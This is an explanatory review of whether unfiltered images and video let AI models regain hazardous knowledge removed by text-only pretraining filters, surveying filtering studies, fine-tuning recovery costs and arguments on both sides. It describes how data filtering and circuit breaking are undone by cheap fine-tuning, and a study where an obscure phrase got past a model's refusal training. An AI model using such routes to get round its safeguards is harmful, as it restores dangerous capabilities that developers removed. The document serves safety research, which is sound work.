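# Whether unfiltered images and video undermine text-only filtering of hazardous training data

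## How text filters work and how images enter training

Text-only filtering aims to keep hazardous knowledge out of an AI model. Before training, developers remove material on biological, chemical and other weapons from the data, identifying it by its text alone. The published tests of this method used models trained only on text. Many leading models also train on images and video, which can contain information missing from the accompanying text. One view is that this visual material restores a meaningful part of the knowledge that filtering removed. Another is that hazardous visual material is too rare, or transfers too poorly into text, to matter.

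Visual-only content is information present in an image or video but not stated in its caption, the surrounding text or a transcript. As a harmless example, suppose a developer wants a model that cannot explain how to tie a certain climbing knot, and removes every text on the subject. A photograph of the half-tied knot remains on the web, captioned only "step 4". It shows which strand the free end passes under, a detail missing from the caption.

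### Scores, thresholds and removal

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a model's training. The model learns to predict each token (a word or fragment of a word) from the ones before it, over hundreds of billions and often trillions of tokens. Filtering targets this stage because most of the model's factual knowledge comes from it, and users cannot extract a fact the model never learned.

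A filter scores each document for how likely it is to concern the unwanted subject and removes those that score above a threshold. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline of this kind for biology. It starts with a blocklist, a set of keywords that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Documents containing fewer than two of those keywords, about 92% of the pretraining documents, pass straight through. The rest can go to a classifier, a small language model trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, which outputs the probability that a text is of the unwanted kind. Running it took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train the main model. For stricter filtering, a developer can skip the classifier and remove everything the blocklist flags. O'Brien and colleagues did this for the main pretraining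 stage, which removed 8.42% of the documents.

The filter will make mistakes at any threshold. It will miss some hazardous documents (false negatives), such as a page that describes the knot under a regional name missing from the blocklist, and remove some harmless ones (false positives), perhaps a page on neckties. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, a tradeoff that O'Brien and colleagues deliberately favored.

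The photograph captioned "step 4" gets past the filter for a different reason. A training item can be written as a pair (t, v), where t is its text and v is its image or video. A text-only filter computes a score s(t) from the text alone, so two items with the same text get the same score whatever their images or videos show. The caption "step 4" scores the same under a photograph of a knot as under one of a half-built bookshelf. A better text classifier would not help, because no function of t alone can tell the two items apart.

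### What text comes with a picture

The amount of text a filter can score depends on the form of the visual data. The most common form is the captioned image. A caption is the text that a dataset pairs with a picture, and on the web it is usually alt-text, the brief description that a page's code attaches to an image. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) compares captions with web pages that keep their pictures in place among the paragraphs. It found that a token of ordinary text was worth about 0.013 of a caption token for learning to predict captions, but about 1.34 of a token from the pages with pictures for learning to predict those pages. Part of that difference must come from the need to interpret the picture, but it is also consistent with captions being unlike ordinary prose. A classifier trained on whole documents may well do worse on captions,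 and a rule that needs two blocklisted words will rarely flag a caption three words long.

Developers sometimes replace web captions with machine-written ones. If a captioning model writes "the free end passes under the second loop", a text filter can score information that was previously only in the image. The developer then depends on what the captioning model describes.

Web pages with pictures, called interleaved documents, give the filter far more text to score. An article on the knot scores high because of its text, and its photographs are removed with it if the developer discards the whole document, not just the flagged text. A travel diary with the same photograph stays in the training data because its text scores low.

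Scanned pages can enter training as text or as images. Usually a parser converts each page to plain text and the model trains only on that text, so a filter can read all the words, but any diagrams are lost. In *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead trained on images of the pages, without extracting the text. The same scientific PDFs came to roughly 80 billion tokens as parsed text and 20 billion as visual tokens, which are numerical vectors that represent patches of an image. With this method, even a page full of printed words gives a text filter nothing to check. A developer could still run a parser to produce text for the filter, but training does not require that extra step.

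Narrated video comes with a transcript of the speech. Transcripts of demonstrations tend to be full of phrases like "now bring this round here", which are incomplete without seeing the speaker's hands. A transcript may therefore show the filter that a video is about knots without ever giving the method, but the topic alone can be enough to remove the whole clip. Silent video has no transcript. Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026) write in *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* that current multimodal models use video mainly through text, by pairing sampled frames with captions or with questions and answers. In their own experiment, they continued training a small language model on frames from about 7 million YouTube clips, without any text, for a total of 64.4 billion visual tokens. A text filter could have checked at most the videos' titles. However, they sampled only one frame every five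 seconds, which can miss a quick hand movement.

Multimodal data made up between about a quarter and seven tenths of the training data in three recent reports. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, trained on 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion of image-text data, including the positions that images occupy. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, used about 520 billion tokens of each. *InternVL3.5* (2025), the report on a family of openly released models, gives a ratio of text-only to multimodal data of about 1 to 2.5. These shares indicate how much material a text filter may be scoring on little evidence, but they don't measure how much of it is hazardous.

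### What the loss counts

Whether the model learns anything from the photograph of the knot depends on the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For text, the model takes in the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so the loss is close to zero when that probability was high and grows as the probability falls. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in the direction that reduces the loss.

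An image encoder (a network that turns pixels into vectors) converts patches of an image into visual tokens, and a further layer maps these into the same space as the word tokens. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) describes a typical input order: system instructions, then the visual tokens, then the user's question. The model predicts the answer from this whole sequence.

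In many vision-language models the loss covers only the text positions. *Intern-S1* (2025), the report on a scientific model, gives the formula:

L = −Σ wᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over those positions i where xᵢ is text.

The visual tokens appear only after the bar, which means the model can use them but is not trained to predict them. *InternVL3* (2025) describes the same restriction. The weight wᵢ in Intern-S1 is one over the square root of the number of tokens that count towards the loss, so a four-token caption has a total weight of 2 and a 400-token passage has a total weight of 20. Short captions therefore count for more per token than long passages, but for less overall.

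In the knot example, the model receives the photograph and must predict "step 4". Training strengthens its use of whatever visual features help with that prediction. These might include the state of the rope, if the model has to tell step 4 from step 3, or only the look of an instruction manual. The loss doesn't require the model to represent the route of the rope's free end. That route would become useful for prediction if another picture of the same knot had a more detailed caption, or if the following paragraph began "once the end is under the loop". What the model learns from an image therefore depends on what helps predict the nearby text, and how much it learns is an empirical question.

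Wu and colleagues measured the general effect of training on images by training a matched pair of models at each of six sizes. One model in each pair received real image patches, while the other received the same empty padding in every image position. The text, its order and the settings were identical. Real images lowered the loss on the words in image-text examples, and this relative advantage grew from about 3.4% to 8.1% as computation increased. On text without images, the two models' losses stayed within about 0.13% of each other. This small gap offers only limited reassurance about text-only filtering, because the average loss on ordinary text would barely change if a model had learned a handful of rare facts from images. The paired models also differed on some spatial problems posed purely in words.

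Models that generate images are also trained with a loss on the image itself. Tong and colleagues mix the encoded image with random noise, have the model predict the difference between the clean image and the noise, and penalise the squared error. Their total loss is the ordinary text loss plus three times this image loss. A model that draws the rope along the wrong route therefore has a higher loss, whatever the caption says.

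A model can be trained with a loss on images without generating pictures. In their main method, Hwang and colleagues had a language model predict the next visual token from the previous ones, with no text loss during that stage. Zhang and colleagues' main method had the model pick the correct next patch of a page from among other patches. For models trained this way, the argument that pixels matter only through the words beside them does not hold.

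### Adapter models and unified models

An adapter model is a language model that its developers first trained on text and later connected to an image encoder. It takes in images and outputs text, and in the standard recipe its loss covers only text, as in the formula above. A unified model handles text and images in one network and can generate both, so its loss covers both. A unified model can therefore be trained to predict the photograph of the knot as well as use it as context, for instance when the caption comes before the photograph in the training example.

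*Intern-S1* notes that developers often freeze certain layers of the language model while adding vision, meaning that they hold those weights fixed. In an adapter model, they can freeze the whole language model and train only the encoder and the connecting layer. Text-only questions then pass only through weights that have not changed, so no experiment is needed to show that unfiltered images cannot affect the answers. Partial freezing gives no such guarantee, and *InternVL3*, *InternVL3.5* and *Intern-S1* all update every parameter.

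Some models fall between the two labels. *InternVL3* mixes images into pretraining itself (native or early-fusion training) but predicts only text, so it is neither an adapter model in the strict sense nor a unified one. A unified model can also start as a text model. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) starts from a language model trained on text and then adds image tasks. During that later stage, the loss on plain text changed only slightly, while the losses on image tasks fell substantially. It is therefore safer to judge a model by which weights the image stage updated and which positions carried a loss than by its label.

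Training with an image loss encourages the network to store visual detail, but does not necessarily make that detail available for other purposes. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) found that learning to generate images had a neutral effect on a model's other abilities.

### Three ways the knowledge could come back

If the weights do retain something about the knot, the model could correctly explain step 4 in answer to a text-only question. It could also use what it retained to say what comes next when a user supplies an image, such as a photograph of a half-tied rope, or to draw step 4 on request.

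A model that recalls a fact when tested with an image may not recall it when tested with a written description, or the reverse. For this reason, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) test the same fact both ways in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) report models that accurately draw things they cannot describe, and warn that filtering only one form of data could leave unsafe concepts in a model's memory.

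When a user supplies an image, some of the information comes from the user rather than the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use biological information given as text in the prompt, and a model with good vision could presumably do the same with a photograph. This limits what filtering can achieve, whether or not the training images were clean. Models that can generate images raise a separate concern, because a correct picture of one step in a procedure may be all a person needs, and a test that only checks written answers would miss it.

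The main question is whether images leak knowledge into a model's answers to text-only queries, because text filters aim to remove verbal knowledge and their published tests measured it. In the knot example, the model would have to learn enough from a photograph labelled "step 4" to state correctly which strand the free end passes under, without an image of the rope in the query.

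## What the text-filtering studies tested and left out

Researchers measure the effect of a text filter by training two otherwise identical models, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered dataset, and comparing their scores. O'Brien and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights), each trained on 550 billion tokens. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, did it at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both groups kept the amount of training equal, so less training could not explain a lower score.

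Both groups measured proxy knowledge, meaning harmless knowledge close to a hazardous subject, rather than whether a model could help someone build a weapon. They took their questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test that subject experts wrote for this purpose. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used a more distant proxy. They removed medicine from the training data while trying to keep biology, because the models they could afford to train were too small to show any dangerous ability. Proxies make this research safe to publish, but a result about medicine carries over to weapons only if the two kinds of knowledge are spread through the training data in a similar way, including how much of each appears in pictures.

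### How much knowledge the filters removed

O'Brien and colleagues built a strong and a weak version of their filter. For the first 500 billion tokens, both discard every document that the blocklist flags. They differ in the last 50 billion, which contain more instructional and specialist text. The strong filter still discards every flagged document in this stage, and this removed 9.36% of the stage's documents. The weak filter passes flagged documents to the classifier before discarding any, and it removed 4.96%.

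A model can beat chance on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the test, without knowing any biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter sets of questions. For the first, they dropped the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The second is a cloze test of 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options together. The model assigns a probability to each answer separately, and the answer with the highest probability after a correction for length counts as its choice.

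The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on the cloze test. On the 868 multiple-choice questions, they scored below the unfiltered model, though not as low as models treated with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of an unwanted subject. O'Brien and colleagues report that the strong filter lowered scores only slightly on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark of general ability, and that the weak filter lowered them little or not at all.

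Chen and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Their filter was a small language model trained to recognise weapons-related content. At their chosen threshold, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25% that guessing would achieve:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model's advantage over guessing was about 33% smaller than the unfiltered model's. Subtracting the guessing rate is reasonable, since a model that knew nothing would still score 25%. But the drop is only 2.9 percentage points, and the unfiltered model was not far above chance. Chen and colleagues give a margin of ±0.4 points on each accuracy. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%.

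Chen and colleagues compared classifiers on documents that a language model had written for the test. The best was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of the unwanted content. It scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines the share of hazardous documents a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The small trained classifier scored 0.94. But when they combined the two in a two-step filter for real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained without filtering. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. Captions and video transcripts differ from both, so a high score on either kind of document is weak evidence that a classifier would work on them.

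Filtering also seems to work better for some targets than others. O'Brien and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work on toxic language, in which models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can only get from a small part of its data, but not for general tendencies. If that is right, a text filter's success depends on whether the facts appear elsewhere in the training data. Their models were not trained on images or video, which could have been another source.

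### Compute slowdown and the effect of scale

Rathi and Radford report the largest effect of any of these studies, a "compute slowdown" of about 7,000 times. They trained text-only models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and compared document filtering, which discards whole pages, with token filtering, which works on individual words or fragments. If a hiking guide had one paragraph on treating a sprained ankle, token filtering would take out the medical words and keep the rest. In the stricter version, called removal, a neutral placeholder replaces each medical token and the model gets no training signal from it.

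The slowdown measures how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to match a filtered model's loss on medical text. Rathi and Radford plotted the loss of their unfiltered models against computation, with both on logarithmic scales, and read off the computation C₀ at which an unfiltered model would have the same loss as a filtered model trained with computation C. The slowdown is C / C₀. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, it was around 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal, so the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation.

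That sounds like near-total ignorance, but the number is large partly because loss falls so slowly as computation grows. If the loss follows a power law, L = aC^(−α), then

slowdown = (L_filtered / L_unfiltered)^(1/α),

where both models used the same computation. With α = 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, a medical loss 19% higher gives a slowdown of about 30, and a loss 56% higher gives about 7,000. The larger figure also seems to depend on extending the unfiltered models' line below the smallest of them. If training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, the 1.8-billion-parameter model used only about 900 times the computation of the 61-million one.

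Other tests measured the filtered models' abilities more directly. The models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores on science and humanities questions stayed about the same. When Rathi and Radford asked common health questions and had another language model grade the written answers, the token-filtered models were at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered one. Document filtering had a smaller effect. Some answers were fluent but wrong, such as one that listed cancer as a cause of dry lips.

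The slowdown grew with model size for both methods. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The paper mainly studies a different technique, which stores each sensitive subject in a separate part of the network that a developer can switch off, but it includes filtered models for comparison. The sensitive subjects were virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, plus the programming language Lisp as a stand-in for specialised code. In the tests of scale, the filter kept text on virology and removed text on the other three.

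Roland and colleagues use a compute ratio, on which, unlike the previous measure, lower values mean more effective filtering. The ratio is the fraction of its training run that the unfiltered model needed to reach the filtered model's loss. A ratio of 1 means that filtering did not reduce what the model learned, and a ratio near 0 means that the filtered model learned almost nothing about the subject. For the removed subjects, the ratio fell as models got larger, but it stayed close to 1 for general data. When half the training data had no subject labels, so that unlabelled sensitive documents stayed in, the ratio was 0.85, which suggests that filtering is somewhat sensitive to missed examples.

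They offer a plausible explanation for the trend. A small model improves on physics papers mostly by learning grammar and common words, which it can pick up from any text. A larger model also learns the physics, which requires text about physics. If so, the trend is hard to extend to models trained on images. The gap widens because the text left after filtering cannot teach the missing facts, but diagrams and photographs might teach some of them.

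A study of protein models suggests that the trend extends beyond language models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins but had little effect on their performance on others, and the effect grew with model size. On one prediction task, the filtered models' improvement with size on viral proteins was only 36% of the unfiltered models' improvement, compared with 99% on other proteins. Like the language studies, this one used a single kind of data for both training and testing.

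### Retraining a filtered model

When developers release a model's weights, anyone can train the model further on hazardous or proxy text to try to restore the knowledge that filtering removed. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models against this adversarial fine-tuning, using about 305 million tokens of biology papers from the WMDP project over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. Circuit breaking failed after a small amount of the same training.

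Further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking, but it did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of the proxy subject. This is the most useful result for the question about images, because adding vision to a language model also means training it further. It suggests that more training does not restore the knowledge unless the new data contains something relevant. But Wikipedia text is very different from several hundred billion tokens of images and captions, so the result may not carry over.

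Studies that used other measures found much weaker resistance. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the medical experiment with text-only models of up to about 1 billion parameters, removing documents, starting with the most medical, until they had cut 20% of the training tokens. They then measured how many tokens of medical articles a filtered model had to train on to match the unfiltered model's loss on such articles. At the largest size, this took only about 100,000 tokens after document filtering and about 230,000 after token filtering. Their own method, which adds occasional training steps that push the model away from predicting medical text, raised the figure to 2.09 million.

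These figures are not directly comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi's models were smaller and trained on far less data. A model can also lower its average loss on medical articles by picking up their style and vocabulary, while answering specific questions probably takes more than that. Still, the gap is large enough that calling a model "resistant to fine-tuning" means little without naming the test used.

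Maiwald and colleagues could restore their largest protein model's performance with about 80 US dollars of computing time, and they estimate that a single full fine-tuning run from *Deep Ignorance* costs about 50 dollars. O'Brien and colleagues concede that computation is cheap but expect good training material to be harder to obtain, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than 200,000 dollars to make. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that removing information explains the *Deep Ignorance* models' resistance to tampering at all.

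How easily someone can retrain a model is separate from how much hazardous knowledge it has on release. A text filter that someone could undo with 50 dollars of fine-tuning would still be useful for a model whose weights stay private. The fine-tuning results mainly show that a filtered model can still learn the subject from relevant text, and none of these studies tried relevant images.

### Information supplied in the prompt

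O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers to test how well their filtered models could use supplied information. The closed-book version gives the filtered model only the question, and the open-book version adds the abstract, which contains the answer.

O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models scored close to random guessing on the closed-book questions but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given the abstract. The small remaining gap may come from background knowledge that helps in reading an abstract. Circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use the abstracts, so it complements filtering. But every combination failed when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract.

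This limits what filtering can do for a model with a search tool, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same tool without the model. They also see a possible benefit, which is that a developer could give trusted users a model connected to a database of sensitive research and give everyone else the same model without it.

The two versions of the test would also work well for studying images. The closed-book version would be a text-only question about the knot, and the open-book version would add a photograph of the half-tied rope.

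### Filtering studies that used images

None of the language studies trained a model on images. O'Brien and colleagues list as a limitation that they studied only "unimodal" models, which handle a single kind of data, and they suggest training larger, more capable or multimodal models in future. They also note that real biological risk may depend on abilities that WMDP-Bio does not measure, such as multimodal reasoning. Chen and colleagues do not discuss images in their post. For future work, they suggest better classifiers, other ways of choosing what to remove, and fine-tuning.

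Other researchers have filtered images, but for models that produce pictures. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time after training on a pool with no images that the labelling system had flagged as unsafe, and 23.1% of the time when the pool consisted of real rather than synthetic images. Further training on only safe images raised the 16.6% rate to 25.3%. The paper rules out unsafe images that the labelling system missed as the explanation for the remaining unsafe output, so removing examples of a category did not remove the ability to draw it.

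That result is weaker evidence against filtering than it looks, because it concerns a different kind of target. An unsafe picture can combine harmless things, and a generator may be able to assemble it from those parts. The route of a rope through a particular knot is a specific fact, which is closer to what O'Brien and colleagues removed.

*Pristine Models* (2026) takes another approach to image generators, dividing a dataset of image-caption pairs by whether they contain a listed concept, such as a celebrity, a copyrighted character or a weapon. The model trains on both parts, but in a way meant to keep what it learns from the unsafe part separable, so that a developer can remove it afterwards. The test is again whether the model can draw the concept.

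Neither paper covers the case where a developer filters the text, leaves the images unfiltered and then asks the model questions in words. The language studies use the right kind of questions but include no images, while the image studies test pictures rather than answers.

| Study | Models and training data | Subject removed | Main result | Images in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters; 550 billion tokens of text | Biology close to weapons | Near chance on the cloze test; still below the unfiltered model after 305 million tokens of fine-tuning | None; named as a limitation |
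| Chen and colleagues | "Medium" size; pretraining data not specified | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with chance at 25% | Not discussed |
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters; educational web text | Medicine | Slowdown of about 30 times (documents) or 7,000 times (token removal) | None |
| Roland and colleagues | 50 million to 5 billion parameters; web text, code and papers | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code | Gap on removed subjects grew with model size | None |
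| Glarou and Jaggi | 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters; educational web text | Medicine | About 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning undid document filtering at the largest size | None |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 8 million to 3 billion parameters; protein sequences | Viral proteins | Gap grew with model size; recovery cost about 80 dollars | None |

### What the results imply for models trained on images

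Write K(T, V) for a model's score on text-only queries about the removed subject, after training on text T and visual data V. Let T′ be the filtered text. The language studies measured

K(T, ∅) − K(T′, ∅),

where ∅ means no visual data. A leak through images would show up in a different quantity,

K(T′, V) − K(T′, V′),

where V′ is the same visual data with the hazardous content taken out. The first difference does not determine the second. Suppose a text filter reduces a model's score on questions about the climbing knot from 80% to chance. Unfiltered photographs might then leave the score where it is or bring it back to 70%, and both outcomes are compatible with everything in the table.

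A leak through images would be much easier to detect if the unfiltered model scored well above chance. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the filter lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. If images restored a third of that, the score would rise by about one point, which is hard to distinguish from noise when each accuracy has a margin of ±0.4. The unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues trained, by contrast, scored above 50% on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing scores 25%.

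The text-filtering results also apply to an adapter model if its developer froze the whole language model while adding vision. It is uncertain whether they still apply once training on images changes the language model's weights.

The text studies' ranking of filtering methods could reverse on pages with pictures. Token removal did far better than document filtering on medicine, but on a web page with photographs, a token filter that only checks words would hide the sentences about the knot and leave the photographs in place, whereas document filtering would discard both. This problem did not arise for Rathi and Radford, whose pages contained only text. Neither method catches a picture with a harmless caption, a gap that Aerni and colleagues point out in filters that search captions for terms related to nudity.

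The existing tests could also miss a real leak in a model trained on images, or indicate one that doesn't exist. They might miss a leak because the open-book questions came from abstracts and the loss measurements use written articles, so both concern knowledge that someone has already put into words. A model might learn something from a photograph that papers rarely spell out, such as how a material should look at a certain stage.

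Scores on the proxy questions might also rise without any leak. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, expecting this to suppress their knowledge further, but the scores often rose instead. They guess that the documents made the models more familiar with biological concepts, which helped the models eliminate wrong options without knowing the right answer. Training on thousands of harmless laboratory photographs could plausibly have the same effect. To tell whether a higher score after training on images reflects a leak, researchers would therefore need to compare the model with one trained on similar images that do not show the facts in question.

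## The two views and where they part

No published study appears to have compared a text-filtered model trained on unfiltered images with the same model trained on filtered ones, so both views currently rest on arguments about what such a comparison would find. The leak view is that unfiltered visual data restores a meaningful part of the capability removed by text filtering, and the negligible-leak view is that it restores too little to matter.

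How much is "meaningful"? One natural measure is the share of the filter's effect that the images undo:

R = [K(T′, V) − K(T′, V′)] / [K(T, V′) − K(T′, V′)]

Suppose a model trained on cleaned images scores 80% on text-only questions about the climbing knot with the full training text and 25% with the filtered text. If unfiltered photographs raise the filtered model's score to 36%, then R = (36 − 25)/(80 − 25) = 0.2. A developer worried about weapons might find 0.2 alarming, and someone else could call it small, so two people could agree about the result and still disagree about whether there is a leak.

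### The leak view

The argument starts from the fact that a text-only filter does not process pixels, which matters only if developers have no second filter that does. Some developers do check pixels, but for other content. *MONET* (2026) describes an open dataset for training image generators, whose developers ran two open-source detectors and an internal classifier for "not safe for work" (NSFW) images. They removed the 1.19 million images flagged by at least one of the three, leaving 118.6 million. They then inspected the 100 nearest neighbours of a small set of known NSFW images by hand and found no more. The search was careful but covered only one kind of content, and a detector trained on nudity is unlikely to flag a half-tied rope. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, lists filters for NSFW content and personal data but leaves detection tailored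 to individual harms for the future.

The next premise is that captions often omit what an image shows. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, give an example from COCO, a standard collection of captioned everyday photographs. They turned images and captions into vectors and measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Two photographs of small birds on branches had captions with a similarity of 0.97, but the images had a similarity of −0.06. A text filter would treat those two photographs as nearly the same. Caption and image similarity differed by more than 0.4 in about 2% of such comparisons. That percentage is only a rough guide to how much captions omit, because it also counts similar images with dissimilar captions. Alt-text probably omits more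 than COCO captions, which are full sentences about the picture.

Some practical techniques are also easier to show than to write. People learn knots from diagrams, and a baker can show in seconds what properly kneaded dough looks like but may struggle to describe it in a paragraph. If some hazardous work includes such steps, texts about it may be incomplete, and images may supply what is missing. The premise is plausible for manual skill and for judging when a material looks right, but less plausible for planning or choosing materials.

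What a model learns from images can change its written answers only if some of it carries over into text. Wen and colleagues found that facts taught through images partly carried over to questions in words. In the knot example, the model might learn from millions of harmless captions how people describe ropes, loops and ends. If its weights also retain the shape of the half-tied knot, it might apply that vocabulary to the shape and produce a description that no caption contained.

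The last premise is that if a model needs only a certain number of examples to learn a fact, a tiny share of a very large dataset could supply them. If one image in a million (an invented rate) showed something the filter was meant to remove, a dataset the size of *MONET* would contain about 119 such images, and one with ten billion images would contain 10,000.

The argument depends most on the premise about transfer. If that premise is false, the model's written answers won't change even if the others are true, as happens when a developer freezes the language model while adding vision. This premise is also in some tension with the others. Aerni and colleagues expected modal aphasia, their name for a model's failure to describe what it can accurately draw, to be worst for things that models often see but people rarely describe in detail, which is close to a definition of visual-only content.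 And if even an expert struggles to put a technique into words, a text-only query seems a poor way to get it out of a model.

### The negligible-leak view

Someone who thinks the leak is negligible can argue that a hazardous procedure depends on names, quantities and conditions, which people mostly write down. A photograph of a cake shows neither the oven temperature nor the weight of the flour. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that filtering works for precise facts. If the precise details are in text, removing that text removes them, whatever the pictures show.

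This premise is the most important one for the negligible-leak view, because it concerns the procedures themselves and would hold for any model design. Its one serious weakness is that people also write things down inside images. A scanned page, lecture slide, screenshot or bottle label can contain exactly the names and quantities in question where a text filter can't read them, as in the page images that Zhang and colleagues used for training. So the premise has to be that the precise details appear mostly in text that the filter can process, which is a stronger claim than that people write them down.

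Defenders of text-only filtering also argue that images of hazardous procedures usually appear beside text that the filter catches. This seems right for interleaved documents if the developer discards the whole document. It is much less certain for datasets of image-caption pairs, which keep the image and its alt-text but drop the rest of the page, including the article text that would have led the filter to flag it.

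The training loss also often covers only text, so the model gets no direct reward for learning pixels. This makes learning from images less efficient, but it may not prevent it. Wen and colleagues detected traces of numbers that were visible in training images but irrelevant to the task, although their attempts to make the model state those numbers almost always failed. Models trained with a loss on images do get a direct reward for learning pixels.

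Even if the model does learn something from the pixels, it may be unable to put it into words. Gideoni and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect this in adapter models, where a simple layer often has to translate the image encoder's vectors into the language model's. Let vᵢ be the vector for concept i in the vision model and wᵢ its vector in the language model. A linear map that takes every vᵢ to its wᵢ exists if and only if every linear relation among the image vectors also holds among the word vectors:

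whenever Σ aᵢvᵢ = 0, it must also be true that Σ aᵢwᵢ = 0.

If an exact linear translation exists between the two kinds of representation, and the vision model represents a zebra as a horse plus stripes, the language model must do the same. The researchers tested this with 746 concepts in 15,455 analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". For each analogy, they checked whether adding the difference between the first two vectors to the third came close to the fourth. The right concept was among the ten nearest candidates more than 75% of the time for every text model and less than 45% of the time for every vision model, so no exact linear translation can exist. The mismatch comes from differences in what images and text contain, so they expect larger models to have it too.

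They also report that, as a practical consequence, a vision-language model failed to recognise a concept that was missing from the paired images and text used to join its vision and language halves, even though both halves had already learned it. In a text-filtered model, the language half may not have learned the concept, which should make transfer even harder.

This is good evidence that learning does not pass freely between the two halves, but it doesn't show that nothing passes. The theorem rules out an exact map, but an approximate one might be enough to work out which strand goes under. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that vision models did poorly partly because countries, cities and abstract ideas are hard to capture in pictures, but a knot is easy to capture. Their recognition test also starts from an image, whereas the main question here is about a query in words. The theory applies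 best to vision and language models trained separately, so a unified model might do better.

The final premise is that scattered fragments do not make a usable procedure. A model might learn one step from a photograph and another from a video without learning that they belong together or in what order. Wen and colleagues found that models often failed to combine two linked facts even when they had learned both. However, a more capable model may fill some gaps by reasoning from general knowledge, and a user who already has most of a procedure may need only one missing step. Existing tests cannot distinguish these cases, since a multiple-choice benchmark like WMDP tests facts one at a time. Images could raise a model's score on such a test without giving it a usable procedure.

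### Who has argued each view

Aerni and colleagues come closest to stating the leak view in print when they warn about filtering only one form of data. They say their work shows this danger, but they did not train a model on filtered data. Their safety experiment used refusal training, with pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for an unsafe subject. The model refused 89% of ordinary requests for such pictures, but only 24% of requests that used an obscure phrase the researchers had earlier taught it to associate with the pictures. This shows that a safeguard applied in text can fail to cover images, but it does not show that images restore verbal knowledge, which the rest of the paper suggests is difficult.

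Wen and colleagues warn that sensitive information from visual data "could inadvertently influence text-based outputs", and they recommend filtering or redacting training data more carefully. Their concern is privacy, for example personal details visible on a web page. The mechanism would be the same for a hazardous technique, but a single image usually doesn't contain a whole technique the way it can contain a whole phone number. Neither paper estimates how much of a text filter's effect images would undo.

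Nobody seems to have published a full case for the negligible-leak view. Gideoni and colleagues give evidence that transfer is poor, but they were studying why vision-language models fail at simple visual tasks and draw no conclusion about filtering hazardous data. O'Brien and colleagues supply the idea that hazardous knowledge is precise, but their call for work on multimodal models suggests they consider the question open.

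Other researchers may have left images out for reasons unrelated to the negligible-leak view, so the omission alone doesn't make them supporters of it. Chen and colleagues, for instance, may have done so because of cost or because they were studying text classifiers. A developer who filters only text may believe that images are harmless, or may not have considered them. Public arguments about filtering seem to be mostly about search tools, fine-tuning and the loss of useful science. The lack of an advocate is weak evidence against the negligible-leak view, because people who think a risk is small rarely write papers about it.

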